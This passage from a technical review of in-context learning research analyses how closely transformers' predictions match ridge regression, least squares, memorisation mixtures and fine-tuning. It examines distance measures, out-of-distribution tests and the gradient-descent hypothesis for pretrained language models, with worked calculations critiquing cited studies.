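All three networks have a relative distance of 0.5, but an equal mixture of the two predictors describes only the one in the top row. Neither predictor, nor any mixture of them, usefully describes the network at distance 5. Relative distances should therefore be reported with the absolute distances, as Wurgaft and colleagues do.

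The score also depends on whether distances are plain or squared. A network at distance 5 from M and √26 (about 5.1) from G scores 1 with squared distances but only 0.55 with plain ones, because being far from both predictors moves the plain score towards 0.5. Plain distances obey the triangle inequality, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. Wurgaft and colleagues found scores outside this range and moved them to the nearest end, which suggests that they used squared distances for regression, as their appendix indicates.

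They mention that such values can come from a network early in training that has learned only the best constant prediction, which in regression is about zero. Suppose we average over prompts from the training tasks and over possible lists. Because G and M are both posterior means, E[MG] equals E[G²], and SPD(G, M) simplifies to E[M²] − E[G²]. The zero predictor's SPD is E[G²] from G and E[M²] from M, so r is −1 and the relative distance is 0. A network that ignores its examples therefore gets the same score as perfect ridge regression. For any particular list, the score will be slightly above or below 0.

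Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the start of training. They include a network only once its distance from the closest mixture has dropped to near the lowest observed. This excludes the zero predictor, but it would not detect a network that stayed off the line throughout training, because the cut-off is relative to that lowest distance.

### A disagreement about the threshold

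Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this because, in their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance keeps rising towards M while the absolute distance from ridge falls.

Both trends can occur together. Let SPD(G, M) be 1, and suppose that an early checkpoint has a relative distance of 0.1 and that its SPD from the closest mixture is 0.5. Its SPD is then 0.51 from G and 1.31 from M. If a later checkpoint has a relative distance of 0.2 and its SPD from the closest mixture is 0.1, its SPD is 0.14 from G and 0.74 from M. The network now approximates ridge better and has also moved towards M, because most of the improvement came from a reduction in errors unrelated to either algorithm.

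Such a network can move closer to both M and ridge only until its unrelated errors are gone. After that, any further movement towards M must increase its distance from ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues expect this to happen at every number of tasks they tested, given enough training, but they did not observe it at the higher numbers. Their largest list also had only 4,096 tasks, well below the 16,384 at which Raventós and colleagues found the threshold for their main network, so the dispute remains open for large K.

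### Forecasting the mixture

Wurgaft and colleagues also predict where on the line a network will be. They model its output as pM + (1 − p)G, with one p for each combination of task count and training time, given by

log(p/(1 − p)) = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the extra loss of G over M on the training tasks. ΔC is the difference in complexity, ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β), where C_M and C_G are the compressed sizes of the programs for M and G, including any data each program needs. The program for M has to include the list, so C_M grows with the number of tasks.

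The formula treats training as a gradual weighing of evidence. At first N is small, the complexity term dominates and p is close to 0. The evidence for M builds up as N grows, though more slowly than N itself because α is positive. The two predictors have equal weight when

N = [ΔC/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5 and a longer list doubled ΔC and halved ΔL, the crossover would take 16 times as many steps. This may explain the task diversity threshold. With a long list, ΔL is so small and ΔC so large that the crossover to M may lie far beyond the end of training.

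The forecast uses the network's outputs but not its weights. For each map, Wurgaft and colleagues fit α, β and γ to the network's predictions at 80% of the combinations of task count and training time, and hold out the other 20%. An earlier method, which fits p separately at every combination, would often need more than 900 numbers for one map.

Across 72 maps with different prompt lengths, dimensions and network widths, the average fit is an R² of 0.97 in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 in balls and urns. The forecast p correlates with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or 0.99 in each setting.

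The R² should be compared with a baseline. In the regression setting with eight dimensions and prompts of 64 pairs, ridge and M make very similar predictions on training tasks once the prompt has more than about eight examples. By a rough calculation, if R² covers all prompt lengths, ridge alone would score about 0.94 against a network that had perfectly memorised a handful of tasks. If so, an R² of 0.97 is less impressive than it seems. The scores of M alone and G alone would show how much the mixture adds.

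In regression, the squared error of the forecast equals the network's SPD from the closest mixture plus (p − relative distance)² · SPD(G, M). Fitting the outputs therefore pushes p towards the relative distance, so the correlation between the two is not independent evidence either. The more impressive result is that three numbers are enough to reproduce the pattern across 11 training runs with very different lists, and removing any of the three makes the fit worse.

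### Where the forecast fails

Wurgaft and colleagues report that the formula also fails in several cases beyond the start of training. In the classification setting with 16 dimensions, networks trained on few tasks are much closer to M than it predicts. The compressed programs for M and G are about the same size there, but the networks behave as if M were much simpler. To recover a good fit, they multiply the size of G's program by five in these three maps, and even then the formula gives M too little weight at some low task counts. Compressed program size is evidently not always a good guide to how easily a transformer learns an algorithm.

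The formula also implies that a network should eventually reach M whenever M has the lower loss, but in practice the relative distance often levels off below 1. Gradually lowering the learning rate brings some networks closer to the forecast, though in one regression experiment this effect appeared when the learning rate took 500 steps to reach its peak and disappeared when it took 5,000. In balls and urns, with networks trained for up to 10 million steps, the crossover time grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as predicted, but the last two crossovers differed from the predicted times.

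The forecast covers only prompts from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues leave new tasks, where M and ridge differ most on long prompts, to future work.

### Does the network average two predictions?

A close fit by a mixture suggests that the network computes both predictions and adds them in fixed proportions. Absolute distances can rule out one alternative, that the network switches at random between M and G. In the table above, a network that switches this way has the same relative distance as one that averages the two, but its SPD from the closest mixture is 0.25. A network with a measured SPD of 0.01 from that mixture could not be switching in this way.

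A network could also reweight the two predictors for each prompt. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to a list of 64 tasks and to the standard normal distribution, then updates on the examples. Its output is always a mixture of M and G, in proportions that depend on the prompt. In eight dimensions, with the noise variance of 1/32 used by Wurgaft and colleagues, four examples from a listed task would typically favour the list by several hundred to one. Its p would therefore rise quickly towards 1 as examples are added. Estimating p separately for each prompt length would show this rise.

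Even if p turned out to be constant, the network could produce the mixture in several ways that give identical outputs. It could make two predictions and average them, or average w_M and w_G first and make one prediction. It could also compute the ridge prediction and add a correction equal to p times the gap between M and G. Wurgaft and colleagues say they do not explain how a transformer weights the two solutions internally. The good fit also does not establish their explanation of how p changes during training, because Carroll and colleagues reach a broadly similar formula from a different measure of complexity.

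Outputs can, however, show that a network is not computing any such mixture. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that M and ridge both depend on the examples only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. If two examples are replaced with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and their labels are treated the same way, XᵀX and Xᵀy stay the same. M, ridge and every mixture of them therefore make the same predictions as before. With standard normal inputs and normal noise, the new prompt is as likely as the original under the training distribution. If the replacement changes a network's prediction by a typical amount c, the network's typical distance from any mixture must be at least c/2.

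A network that passes this test may still match a mixture for an uninteresting reason. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* describes a network that resembled both a memorising and a generalising predictor, mainly because the two predictors gave every outcome nearly equal probability.

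## Testing agreement on inputs unlike the training data

Most of the distances reported so far come from prompts like those used in training, and they put almost no limit on the distance for other prompts. Let g be the gap between two algorithms' predictions, and let P and Q be two distributions over training sets and queries, with densities p and q. Then

SPD under Q = E_P[(q/p)·g²] ≤ (largest value of q/p) × SPD under P.

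This bound helps only if every prompt likely under Q is also reasonably likely under P. For a 20-dimensional normal query, halving the standard deviation makes the largest ratio of Q's density to P's 2²⁰, about a million, and doubling it makes the ratio unbounded. If Q produces prompts that have probability zero under P, the SPD under P can be zero while the SPD under Q takes any value.

Agreement on shifted prompts is also better evidence than agreement on the training distribution, where training itself forces a network towards the posterior mean.

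### Choosing a shift

The simplest shift multiplies every input, including the query, by a constant s and keeps the true weights unchanged. The OLS weights stay the same. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives the weights it would have given on the original inputs with penalty λ/s², and a single gradient step from zero gives weights s² times as large. The table gives expected squared errors for one noise-free example in eight dimensions.

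| Predictor | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 8 | 32 |
| OLS | 7 | 28 |
| One gradient step, α = 0.1 | 7.2 | 57.6 |

If a network computed this gradient step exactly, doubling the inputs would multiply its error by eight and make it worse than always predicting zero. The error of OLS would also rise, by a factor of four, but only because the labels are twice as large. The network's SPD from the gradient step would still be zero. A rise in error is therefore evidence against the network computing a reference algorithm only if the reference would have had a lower error on the same prompts, so the network's predictions should be compared directly with the reference's, as von Oswald and colleagues do with rescaled inputs.

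Longer prompts distinguish algorithms that adjust for the number of examples, n, from those that don't. In eight dimensions, the best single gradient step for 40 examples has a step size of α = 1/49 and a normalised SPD of 0.18 from OLS. If α stays fixed, the SPD rises to 0.70 at 80 examples and 5.7 at 160. If α is instead 40/(49n), it is still 1/49 at n = 40, but the SPD falls to 0.11 at 80 examples and 0.07 at 160.

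Changing the input covariance shows whether a network stores its correction for unequal variances in its weights or computes it from the prompt. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, distinguish shifts in the inputs, in the task and in the query alone. They cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that a single layer of linear attention still predicts well when the tasks or queries change, but not when the input distribution does. Given many examples, the layer predicts with weights close to ΓΛw, where w is the task's true weight vector, Λ is the covariance of the prompt's inputs and Γ is a fixed matrix close to the inverse of the training covariance. ΓΛ is therefore close to the identity for any task or query as long as Λ matches the training covariance.

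### Training inputs from half the space

Garg and colleagues ran the first tests of this kind. Their network stayed reasonably accurate when they added noise to the labels, and when they put the query in a different orthant from the examples, so that its coordinates had a different pattern of signs. Its error also grew little when they doubled the query or shrank it by a factor of up to 16. Larger networks often did much better than smaller ones on shifted prompts even when they were only slightly better on ordinary prompts, so two networks with similar SPDs on the training distribution can behave quite differently elsewhere.

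Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, studied a more severe shift. They used a 12-layer transformer much like Garg and colleagues', with 20-dimensional inputs and prompts of 40 noise-free examples. Before training, they picked a random 10-dimensional subspace A and projected every training input onto it, but they still drew the true weights from a standard normal distribution in all 20 dimensions. They then tested the network on prompts with inputs from A, from the 10-dimensional subspace B perpendicular to A, and from the whole space.

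The network does well on A and much worse on B and on the whole space. Training for two or three times as long makes no noticeable difference.

Hill and colleagues report errors against the true labels rather than SPD, but here SPD can be calculated from those errors. With standard normal weights and no noise, minimum-norm OLS is the posterior mean for any inputs, so the network's excess error over OLS equals its SPD from OLS on each of the three test distributions. Once n reaches 10 on A or B, or 20 on the whole space, OLS is exact and the network's error equals its SPD from OLS.

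The result also rules out ridge regression and gradient descent from zero, which depend on the inputs only through their dot products. Rotating every input and the query together leaves those dot products unchanged, and some rotation turns A into B, so each of these methods must have the same expected error on A as on B. An experimenter could apply this test to individual predictions without choosing a penalty or a step size. If rotating a prompt from A into B typically changes the network's prediction by c, then for every such method the square roots of the network's SPDs on A and on B must add up to at least c.

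One rival explanation is that the network runs OLS on the part of each input that lies in A and ignores the rest. To test this, Hill and colleagues blended the two parts of each input x in varying proportions,

t·(part of x in A) + (1 − t)·(part of x in B),

and compared the network with least squares on the projected inputs, using the original labels. The network's error rises gradually as t falls from 1, and it differs from the error of the projected method, so this explanation fails.

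Training does not teach the network to ignore B. Suppose the network first multiplies each input by a learned matrix. Gradient descent changes each row of this matrix by adding multiples of training inputs. If the training inputs all lie in A, the matrix's effect on inputs in B stays as it was at random initialisation. Hill and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales the update to each parameter separately, so this result does not hold exactly for their network. But the training loss still does not favour any particular response to inputs in B, including that of OLS.

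Hill and colleagues conclude that OLS, gradient descent and similar rules cannot explain how transformers generalise in this task. Their experiment refutes the claim that these transformers compute OLS on all inputs. But it is consistent with the small distances that Akyürek and colleagues measured, because those were averages over the training distribution.

Hill and colleagues also found a sign inside the network that a prompt may be unlike the training data. Across prompts from A, the vectors in the network's last layer vary mainly along two directions. They defined a normal range for these directions from a sample of prompts. About 94% of new prompts from A fall within it, but only 19% of prompts from B. For a network trained on the whole space, the figures are 91% and 93%. A check like this could flag prompts to which an SPD measured on the training distribution may not apply.

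### An error orders of magnitude larger than that of OLS

Hill and colleagues also make a second argument, using prompts from the training distribution. The network and OLS have similar errors when n is below d, but with more examples, the error of OLS is several orders of magnitude lower. Hill and colleagues take this as clear evidence that transformers do not emulate least squares even on familiar prompts.

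The finding is compatible with a small SPD. Without noise, OLS is exact apart from rounding, so its squared error is typically below 10⁻¹⁰ of the squared label even in single precision. At 40 examples, the squared error of Garg and colleagues' network is more than a million times larger, but its predictions are typically off by less than 3% of the size of a typical label. The ratio of the two errors is large mainly because the OLS error is so close to zero.

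Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 would also fail Hill and colleagues' test. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, its expected squared error is about 0.001, compared with a mean squared label of 20. Garg and colleagues' network has a raw squared error of 0.012, about ten times that of ridge. The network's outputs at this prompt length therefore cannot show that it computes OLS rather than ridge with a small penalty. The outputs do rule out a single gradient step, because the best one has a normalised SPD of 0.34 from OLS, which gives a margin of about 0.09.

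Another of their experiments supports the view that the network uses a regression method on shifted prompts. When tested without noise, a network trained on noisy labels has an error similar to ridge regression's and higher than that of OLS or a network trained without noise. The posterior mean for the noisy training data would behave the same way, because it keeps its ridge penalty when the noise is removed.

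### Least squares on projected inputs

In a second version of the experiment, Hill and colleagues drew the inputs from all 20 dimensions and projected the true weights onto A instead. They again found a large error on tasks from B, and they describe the analysis as identical to the first version's. But the optimal predictor is different here, and the failure means something different.

If w lies in A, its dot product with x depends only on the projection of x onto A, so there are 10 unknown weights instead of 20. The posterior mean is therefore ridge regression on the projected inputs, or least squares when the labels have no noise. The table gives expected squared errors for the two methods. An algorithm that always predicts zero has an error of 10.

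| Examples n | OLS, tasks in A or B | Projected least squares, tasks in A | Projected least squares, tasks in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 21.1 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 13.4 |

On tasks from A, projected least squares needs half as many examples as OLS. On tasks from B, the projection removes the part of the input that determines the label, so the method fits what is effectively noise and does worse than always predicting zero, even with 40 examples. We would expect a network that had learned its training task perfectly to fail on B too. The network's failure on B is therefore evidence against it computing OLS, but not against it computing some form of least squares regression.

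The two methods already differ on the training distribution, with an SPD of 5 on tasks from A at n = 10. When Hill and colleagues varied the dimension of the training subspace, the network's error levelled off when the number of examples reached that dimension, whereas OLS would have needed 20 examples every time. They also estimated the implied weights of a network trained on tasks from A. The average length of these weights is 0.35 in A and 0.04 in B, as we would expect if the network had learned to leave B out. However, a typical training task has weights of length about 3.1, so 0.35 is surprisingly small, and the contrast between 0.35 and 0.04 is more informative than either number alone.

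Kwon and colleagues tested the same prediction at intermediate angles. Their training tasks lie in a subspace of dimension r, and their test tasks lie in a subspace tilted away from it by an angle θ. They prove that the best single layer of linear attention, given long enough prompts, projects the true weights onto the training subspace. Its expected squared error is then

r·sin²θ + σ².

Least squares on projected inputs has the same error in this limit. With r = 5 and no noise, the error rises from 0 at θ = 0 to 2.5 at 45° and 5 at 90°, where the layer does no better than always predicting zero. A six-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained in 20 dimensions on prompts of 150 examples, has the predicted error at the angles tested. A match across several angles is less likely to be a coincidence than a single failure on B.

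### Networks that do better than the optimal predictor

An optimal learner's behaviour does not always correctly predict a network's failures. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew weight vectors of length 1 in ten dimensions from a spherical cap, the set of directions within an angle φ of a fixed direction. They trained one network for each of 12 values of φ, from 15° to 180°, with up to 50 examples per prompt, and tested every network at all angles.

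Networks trained with φ below about 120° have low error inside the cap and higher error outside it. Above 120°, the error is low and nearly the same in every direction, including directions almost opposite the centre of the cap. With label noise of variance 0.25, this change happens at about 135°.

The posterior mean could not do this, because it averages weight vectors from the cap. If the test task is at 175° and the cap is 120°, then with many nearly noise-free examples the posterior mean approaches the nearest vector in the cap, which is 55° away. Its expected squared error is then about 2 − 2cos 55°, or 0.85, hardly better than the 1 from always predicting zero. As Goddard and colleagues point out, the network does better outside the cap because it has not learned the optimal predictor for its training tasks.

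Learning the exact boundary of a wide cap would help little in training. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, so knowing that the weights lie inside it hardly improves a prediction. By the excess-error identity, a method that ignores the boundary must therefore be close to the posterior mean on the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues find that networks trained on caps wider than the threshold have errors similar to OLS's, while networks trained on narrow caps beat OLS on short prompts. The covered area cannot be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions the same cap covers only 75% of the sphere and the threshold is still about 120°.

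Goddard and colleagues suggest that Hill and colleagues' networks failed because the test tasks were perpendicular to the training tasks. A more specific difference is that the tasks in A have no component in B, while even a narrow cap contains ten linearly independent vectors. Kwon and colleagues' second experiment shows why this could matter. They trained networks on tasks from two perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces, then tested them on tasks from subspaces in between, which had probability zero in training. With long prompts, the error of both linear attention and the GPT-2-style transformer fell nearly to zero at every angle. A posterior mean that assumes every task lies exactly in one of the two training subspaces would lie in one of them, and its error on tasks halfway between them would be 2.5.

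*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to subspaces that share some directions, and concludes that a network can generalise to any task in the span of its training subspaces but not beyond it. Lying in the span can't be enough for every architecture, because a 15° cap spans all ten dimensions and Goddard and colleagues' network still fails on tasks outside the cap. Kwon, Xu and colleagues' proof covers a single layer of linear attention, whose optimal weights depend on the training tasks only through their average squares and products. Such a layer cannot distinguish two separate subspaces from one Gaussian distribution over their span. A deeper network may be able to distinguish them, and may then specialise in the two subspaces.

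A network's predictions on ordinary training prompts could indicate such specialisation. If the tasks come from two five-dimensional subspaces and there is no noise, a method that fits each subspace separately needs five examples to determine the weights within each one and a sixth to identify the correct subspace. Least squares over the whole span needs ten, so the two methods make different predictions on prompts with six to nine examples. A network that is close to least squares at these lengths should also handle tasks whose weights lie between the subspaces, but one that is already exact at six examples probably won't.

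### Limits on the size of the output

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 transformers of different sizes on functions of a single variable, f(x) = ax + b. They then tested the models on functions with a and b drawn from distributions with a larger standard deviation σ than in training. The table shows the results for a 12-layer model trained with σ = 1. Two exact examples determine the line, so least squares recovers it exactly, and each error in the table is also the squared distance between the model's predictions and those of least squares.

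| σ | Network's squared error | Squared error of always predicting zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | about 0% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 19.2 | 2% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 6% |
| 10 | 73.5 | 199.3 | 37% |

The ratio would stay constant if the network multiplied its predictions by ten whenever the labels grew tenfold, as least squares does. Averaging the labels of the three nearest inputs also scales with the labels, and its error is only 4.0 at σ = 10. The shift therefore distinguishes the network from both least squares and a nearest-neighbour method. Sorting the inputs in the prompt lowers the network's error at σ = 10 by about a fifth, although least squares is exact in either order.

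Naim and colleagues trace the failure to what they call boundary values. Each model's outputs stay within a range whose limits are often close to the smallest and largest training values, even when the correct answer lies far outside it. Training on a wider distribution extends the range but reduces accuracy on small values. Hill and colleagues found a similar dependence on the training data when they rescaled all the inputs. A network trained at one scale failed at others, and training on scales of 1, 2 and 3 greatly reduced the problem.

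Naim and colleagues conclude that their models do not use linear regression. Like Hill and colleagues' result, this is right for regression on all inputs but too broad as a general conclusion. A network that computed the least-squares prediction and then clipped it at a fixed maximum would also do well at σ = 1 and fail at σ = 10, so clipped least squares should be one of the reference algorithms. Plotting the gap between the network and ordinary least squares against the size of the correct output would test for clipping. If the network clips, the gap should be near zero up to the limit and then grow in proportion to the excess. Goddard and colleagues' results fit a limit of this kind, since networks trained only on weights of length 1, with φ of at least about 45°, also handle shorter weights.

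### New kinds of function

A shift can also replace linear functions with another class of functions. A network that computes OLS should make the same errors as OLS on these. For example, if the labels are y = x² and x is standard normal, the best line through the origin is flat. With many examples, OLS predicts almost zero for every query and has a mean squared error of about 3. A network that makes the same predictions would match OLS without having learned the new function.

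*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on functions outside its training classes, a GPT-2 model performs similarly to a method that chooses a function from the training classes and fits it to the examples by gradient descent. The best algorithm to compare a model with on a new task may therefore be one suited to its training tasks.

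The function can also change partway through a prompt. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two variables, with a single function in each training prompt. At test time, they put up to 20 linear examples before up to 20 quadratic ones and asked for a quadratic prediction. More linear examples made the prediction worse, and more quadratic examples improved it by smaller and smaller amounts. Rød and colleagues describe this as interference from earlier context.

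A single least-squares fit to the whole prompt, with linear and quadratic terms, would show the same pattern. With many examples, the fit approaches the average of the two functions, weighted by their numbers of examples. Its squared error on the quadratic function is then proportional to the square of the linear examples' share of the prompt. After 20 linear examples, that square is 0.44 with 10 quadratic examples, 0.25 with 20 and 0.16 with 30. The interference alone is therefore not evidence against regression. However, the networks' behaviour also depended on training order. Networks trained first on linear and then on quadratic functions recovered fastest, and those trained on a random mixture were the least robust. The least-squares fit depends only on the prompt, so it cannot describe all of these networks.

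## Comparing pretrained language models with explicit learning algorithms

An experimenter generated the training prompts of every network discussed so far, and therefore knew the distribution of tasks. A pretrained language model learned from text instead. Let p be the true distribution of the next token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it, and let q be the model's distribution. Then

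expected log loss of q = expected log loss of p + E[KL(p‖q)],

where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the counterpart of the excess-error identity, and it means that training pulls a language model towards p. But nobody can compute p for text, so we can't say how close a model has come, or which textbook algorithm p resembles when the prompt is a list of labelled examples.

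The reference algorithm usually changes too. OLS has no obvious equivalent for deciding whether a film review is positive, so researchers often fine-tune the same model. They update its weights by gradient descent on the examples and then give it the query alone. Fine-tuning is a learning algorithm, and its definition includes the learning rate, the number of passes over the examples, which weights may change, and whether the examples enter together or one at a time.

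### Distances between token probabilities

The simplest substitute for SPD is the share of queries on which two predictors choose the same label, but this ignores confidence. Suppose a prompted model gives "positive" a probability of 0.51 and "negative" 0.49. A fine-tuned model that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 chooses the other label, even though the divergence between the two distributions is only 0.0008. If the fine-tuned model instead gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the labels match but the divergence is 1.57.

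Divergence has limitations too. It depends on the direction of comparison (the 1.57 becomes 0.62 in the other direction), and a token to which one model gives almost no probability can dominate it. It also ignores meaning, so moving probability from "great" to "good" counts the same as moving it from "great" to "terrible" if the probabilities are otherwise equal.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, count how many of their ten most probable tokens two models share. Two models could share all ten and still give opposite answers, because the count ignores rank. They could also each give the same answer 99% probability and share only that one token. A second score is the cosine between the two models' probabilities for the shared tokens, divided by the square root of how many of the ten are not shared. If only one token is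 shared, the cosine is always 1, so the score is 1/3 whatever probabilities the models give that token.

### Prompting as implicit fine-tuning

The dispute over gradient descent in pretrained models began with Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* Their argument starts from an algebraic identity. If gradient descent changes the weight matrix of a linear layer from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW, then ΔW is a sum of products eᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is a training input and eᵢ is an error signal. The layer's output for a query x is therefore

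W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x).

The sum has the same form as linear attention, which adds up "value" vectors, each weighted by the dot product of its "key" vector with the query. Attention to the examples in a prompt therefore acts like a temporary change to a weight matrix. However, the identity holds for any value vectors, so it doesn't show that a language model's value vectors are the error signals of some loss. It also requires removing the softmax that real attention uses.

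Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in two GPT models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks. For in-context learning, they put up to 32 examples in the prompt. For fine-tuning, they updated only the matrices that produce keys and values, in one pass over the same examples in the same order. They then took the queries that the model got wrong without examples but right after fine-tuning, and measured what percentage of them the prompted model also got right. The average was 85.56% for the smaller model and 89.39% for the larger.

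This recall score counts only the successes of fine-tuning, so a perfect classifier would score 100% against any fine-tuned model. On SST-2, a set of film reviews with two labels, the smaller model labels 70.5% of reviews correctly without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with a prompt. The prompted and fine-tuned models must therefore disagree on at least 18.8% of the reviews. Because the prompted model mislabels only 7.3% of reviews, it must also correct at least 75% of the errors the model makes without examples. A recall of 91.84% on this task is therefore weak evidence that prompting especially resembles fine-tuning.

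SST-5, which has five labels, gives somewhat better evidence. The prompted model classifies only 45.0% of the reviews correctly, but its recall is 66.67%. Even so, two unrelated methods would both tend to succeed on the easier reviews.

### Scores from untrained networks

Dai and colleagues also compared vectors inside the network. They recorded each attention layer's output with no examples, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the first vector from each of the other two and took the cosine between the differences. The average was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger, compared with about zero for random changes.

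Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in this score. Dai and colleagues had scaled every vector to length 1 before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the output with no examples is z, of length 1, and two unrelated random changes, r and r′, have length √3 and are at right angles to z and to each other. The new outputs, z + r and z + r′, both have length 2, so scaling them and then subtracting z gives (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. The cosine between these differences is 1/4 because both contain −z/2. Without the scaling, z cancels and the cosine is zero. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

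They then repeated the comparison with networks that could not have learned to learn from prompts. In one, all the weights were random. Another kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and normalisation layers. The table gives averages over the five tasks they report for this control. Its last column gives the same kind of cosine for changes in the attention weights before the softmax.

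| Network | Attention outputs | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The untrained network scores as well as the trained one on attention outputs, so the similarity there must come from the architecture, the shared examples or the score itself, not from an algorithm learned in training. The result for attention weights is less clear, because the trained network has the higher average, mostly due to SST-5, but the untrained one scores slightly higher on two tasks.

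A comparable control for predictions would replace the prompted model with an unrelated classifier of the same accuracy and compute the classifier's recall against fine-tuning. Neither paper reports one.

Deutch and colleagues also object that, with a prompt, a layer's output depends only on the layers below it, whereas the gradient for its weights also depends on the layers above. They designed a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using that layer's own prediction. This raises the average similarity from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention weights, though they caution that its larger gradients might explain some of the gain.

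### Fine-tuning to convergence

Shen and colleagues directly compared the outputs of LLaMa-7B when it was prompted with examples and when it was fine-tuned. They prompted it with between one and eight examples from each of four classification tasks. They fine-tuned it for 200 passes at four learning rates, changing either all the weights or only the value matrix of a single layer. As a benchmark for agreement, they compared the prompted model's outputs when the same examples came in different orders.

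They found a clear gap between prompting and every version of fine-tuning on accuracy, top-ten overlap and the cosine score. With one example, at least one version of fine-tuning nearly matched the accuracy of prompting on each task, but which version did so varied by task, and the output distributions still differed. The gap changed little across models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Part of the gap arises because fine-tuning works badly with so few examples. With eight examples, its accuracy was 0.49 on SST-2 and 0.42 on the news-topic task AGNews. With 512, it rose to 0.75 and 0.69. Shen and colleagues also count an answer as correct only if the right label is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, while Dai and colleagues choose among the permitted labels. If a fine-tuned model gives some other word a higher probability, Shen and colleagues' scoring marks it wrong even if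 it ranks the labels correctly.

Shen and colleagues also found low overlap between most pairs of fine-tuned models when they varied the learning rate and the number of passes. Different versions of gradient descent therefore often fail to match one another by this measure, so the experiment is evidence against only the versions they ran. Those versions do not include Dai and colleagues' single pass over the examples.

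### What the order of examples can rule out

Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples before each update, so it ignores their order. A model whose prediction changes with the order of the examples in its prompt therefore cannot be computing the same function as gradient descent. Shen and colleagues state this as a theorem about exact equality. Since every trained network departs a little from any formula, the size of the change matters more than whether there is one.

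As with SPD, the variance of a model's prediction across orders of the examples adds to its average squared distance from any algorithm that ignores order. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 under half of the orders and 0.5 under the other half. The variance is 0.04, so every algorithm that ignores order is at least 0.2 away in root mean square. Computing this bound doesn't require running the reference algorithm. The bound holds for any learning rate, and it applies to OLS, ridge regression and any Bayesian method that treats the examples as independent draws.

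Shen and colleagues measured how much LLaMa-7B's output probabilities varied across ten orderings of eight AGNews examples. The variation was much larger with prompting than with gradient descent. They found the same pattern in Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent need not use the full batch. If it takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did, the result depends on their order. For example, suppose a model has one weight, starting at zero, and is trained on two examples with input 1 and labels 0 and 1. With a step size of 1/2, the weight ends at 0.5 if the label 1 comes last and at 0.25 if it comes first. Full-batch descent gives 0.5 in either order.

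Shen and colleagues tested two variants that can depend on order, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and prompting was still more sensitive to order. But they measured only every 20 passes, and the sensitivity of fine-tuning fell as training went on. A single pass, where order might matter most, remains untested. The order test therefore rules out a close match between these models and full-batch descent, but it doesn't rule out a match with the sequential version.

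### Later comparisons with fine-tuning

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, removed some of the uncertainty about the task by using artificial languages defined by a grammar. They taught these languages to 18 open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, through either prompts or fine-tuning. They argue that the raw losses of the two methods are not comparable, because both the weights and the text before the test string differ. Instead, they test whether a model's loss is lower on valid strings than on invalid strings one edit away. Fine-tuning usually does better on this test.

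They test whether the two methods learn in the same way by correlating the methods' losses on the same test strings. The correlation is positive but below 0.8, and it tends to fall as the number of examples grows. Correlation ignores a constant offset between the losses, which helps with the problem of comparing raw losses but would also hide a real difference of that kind. If both methods had learned the true distribution, each string would have the same loss under both, and the correlation would be 1. The fall therefore suggests that at least one method is not converging to the true distribution, although small errors could also lower the correlation if valid strings have very similar true losses.

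Replacing the symbols of a language while keeping its grammar affects prompting more than fine-tuning. An explicit procedure for inferring a grammar would ignore the symbols' names, so renaming them is the same kind of test as reordering examples.

Other recent work no longer assumes that gradient descent and prompting have the same effect on a model. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) tries to make gradient descent act more like prompting, which would be unnecessary if the two already had the same effect. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a condition for replacing a prompt with fine-tuned weights. To reproduce the prompted predictions closely, the weights must store nearly as much information about the examples as those predictions carry.

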